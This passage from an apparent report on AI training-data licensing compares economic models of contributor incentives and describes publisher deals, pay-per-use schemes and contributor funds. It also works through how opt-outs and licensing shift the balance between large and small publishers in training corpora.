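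Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment would keep people producing new work. This matters for later models because an illustrator with no customers might keep licensing her old drawings without making new ones.

The five models reach different conclusions partly because they describe different situations:

| Model | What contributors decide | Important assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
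| Gans | Whether to answer a question | They value a public answer, whoever writes it | People answer harder questions |
| Keinan and Ben-Porat | How much to make and share | The platform offers everyone the same terms | A small payment is enough when there are many creators |
| Taitler and colleagues | How much data to share | The developer can buy a substitute | A publisher may pay to share its data |
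| Dai and colleagues | How much effort to make | There is only one buyer | Original work falls furthest short of the ideal |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether to stay and to share | Creators who leave take their data with them | Payment keeps the data but moves sales to AI |

### What publishers are selling

Recent deals often pay for the use of articles in AI answers, which does little to fill gaps in a training corpus. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence that pays publishers according to use. The payment depends on how much of their content the AI uses and whether it credits them, according to Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like”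 collective AI content licensing model* (2026). A publisher may receive less if the AI uses an article only to check a fact.

Cloudflare is testing two ways for websites to charge. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a tool that lets a site set a price for any page or dataset. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that the tool was in a closed test by October. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes the other scheme, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and passes the money to the publisher. Publishers therefore depend on the companies to report accurately.

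Charging for each visit suits retrieval better than training, because a developer can use one copy to train many models. A site could earn money from AI answers and still refuse to let developers train on its content. Developers seem willing to pay for fresh material. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change.

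### Who gets paid

Large owners are in the best position to negotiate. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement between the two companies. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid the Associated Press, having long argued that training was fair use. Other publishers have gone to court instead. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists new lawsuits by Canadian publishers against Anthropic and by American newspapers against Brave Software.

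Some deals also include smaller organisations. Apple offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, including local ones, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. The deals bring their journalism to users of Siri, Apple's digital assistant, but the financial terms are undisclosed.

Most websites are much smaller than a local newspaper. If negotiating a contract costs a developer $10,000 and a specialist medical site's text is worth $500 to the developer, there will be no deal, even if the site would accept $300. A small publisher that blocks crawlers while waiting for an offer may never get one. Large publishers that block crawlers may also lose visits while they wait.

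A contributor fund avoids separate negotiations. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) writes that the stock-photo company Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares part of the revenue among contributors according to how much they supplied. Under this rule, someone with a thousand similar beach photographs could earn far more than someone with one unusual picture of lichen. Chaimanowong also warns that paying by volume may encourage people to upload many AI-made images unless the platform can detect them.

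Money that goes only to the platform can provoke further opt-outs. The Stack Overflow protest began when the company sold access to answers that volunteers had written. On Unsplash, contributors whose work was in the AI dataset were more willing than others to join a paid programme that barred AI training. This does not show that people would accept money to let their work be used for training.

### Does licensing correct the selection effect?

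Licensing can correct a distortion or create one, depending on who opted out. Suppose large and small publishers each supply half the news text in a pool. If opt-outs remove 80% of the large publishers' text and 10% of the small ones', the large publishers' share falls from 50% to 18%. A developer who then licensed all the large publishers' missing text would raise their share to 53%, close to the original.

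If opt-outs instead removed half of each group's text, the shares would stay equal. Licensing only from the large publishers would then raise their share to 67%, and this selection effect would come from the licensing rather than the opt-outs.

The first case is probably closer to the real web, because popular sites refuse AI crawlers much more often than small ones do. Licences that cover training may therefore restore some of the balance between large and small publishers, but not the balance within each group. The corpus would still lack large publishers that are suing the developer and small specialist sites that have opted out, some of which may be the only source of a rare fact. Also, only developers who could afford the licences would have the corrected corpus.

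A statutory licence could cover small owners too. The law would let developers use everyone's work in return for a set payment, without separate contracts. Chaimanowong reports that the European Union has been considering this option, partly because negotiated deals leave out many independent creators.

The effect of payment on which works stay in the training data would depend on whether owners could still refuse. The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 called for both payment and a right to opt out, according to Luo and colleagues. People who objected for reasons other than money could use that right to withdraw, so the training data would continue to lose their work. Without the right, developers could use everything already published, and these people could withhold new work only by not publishing it.
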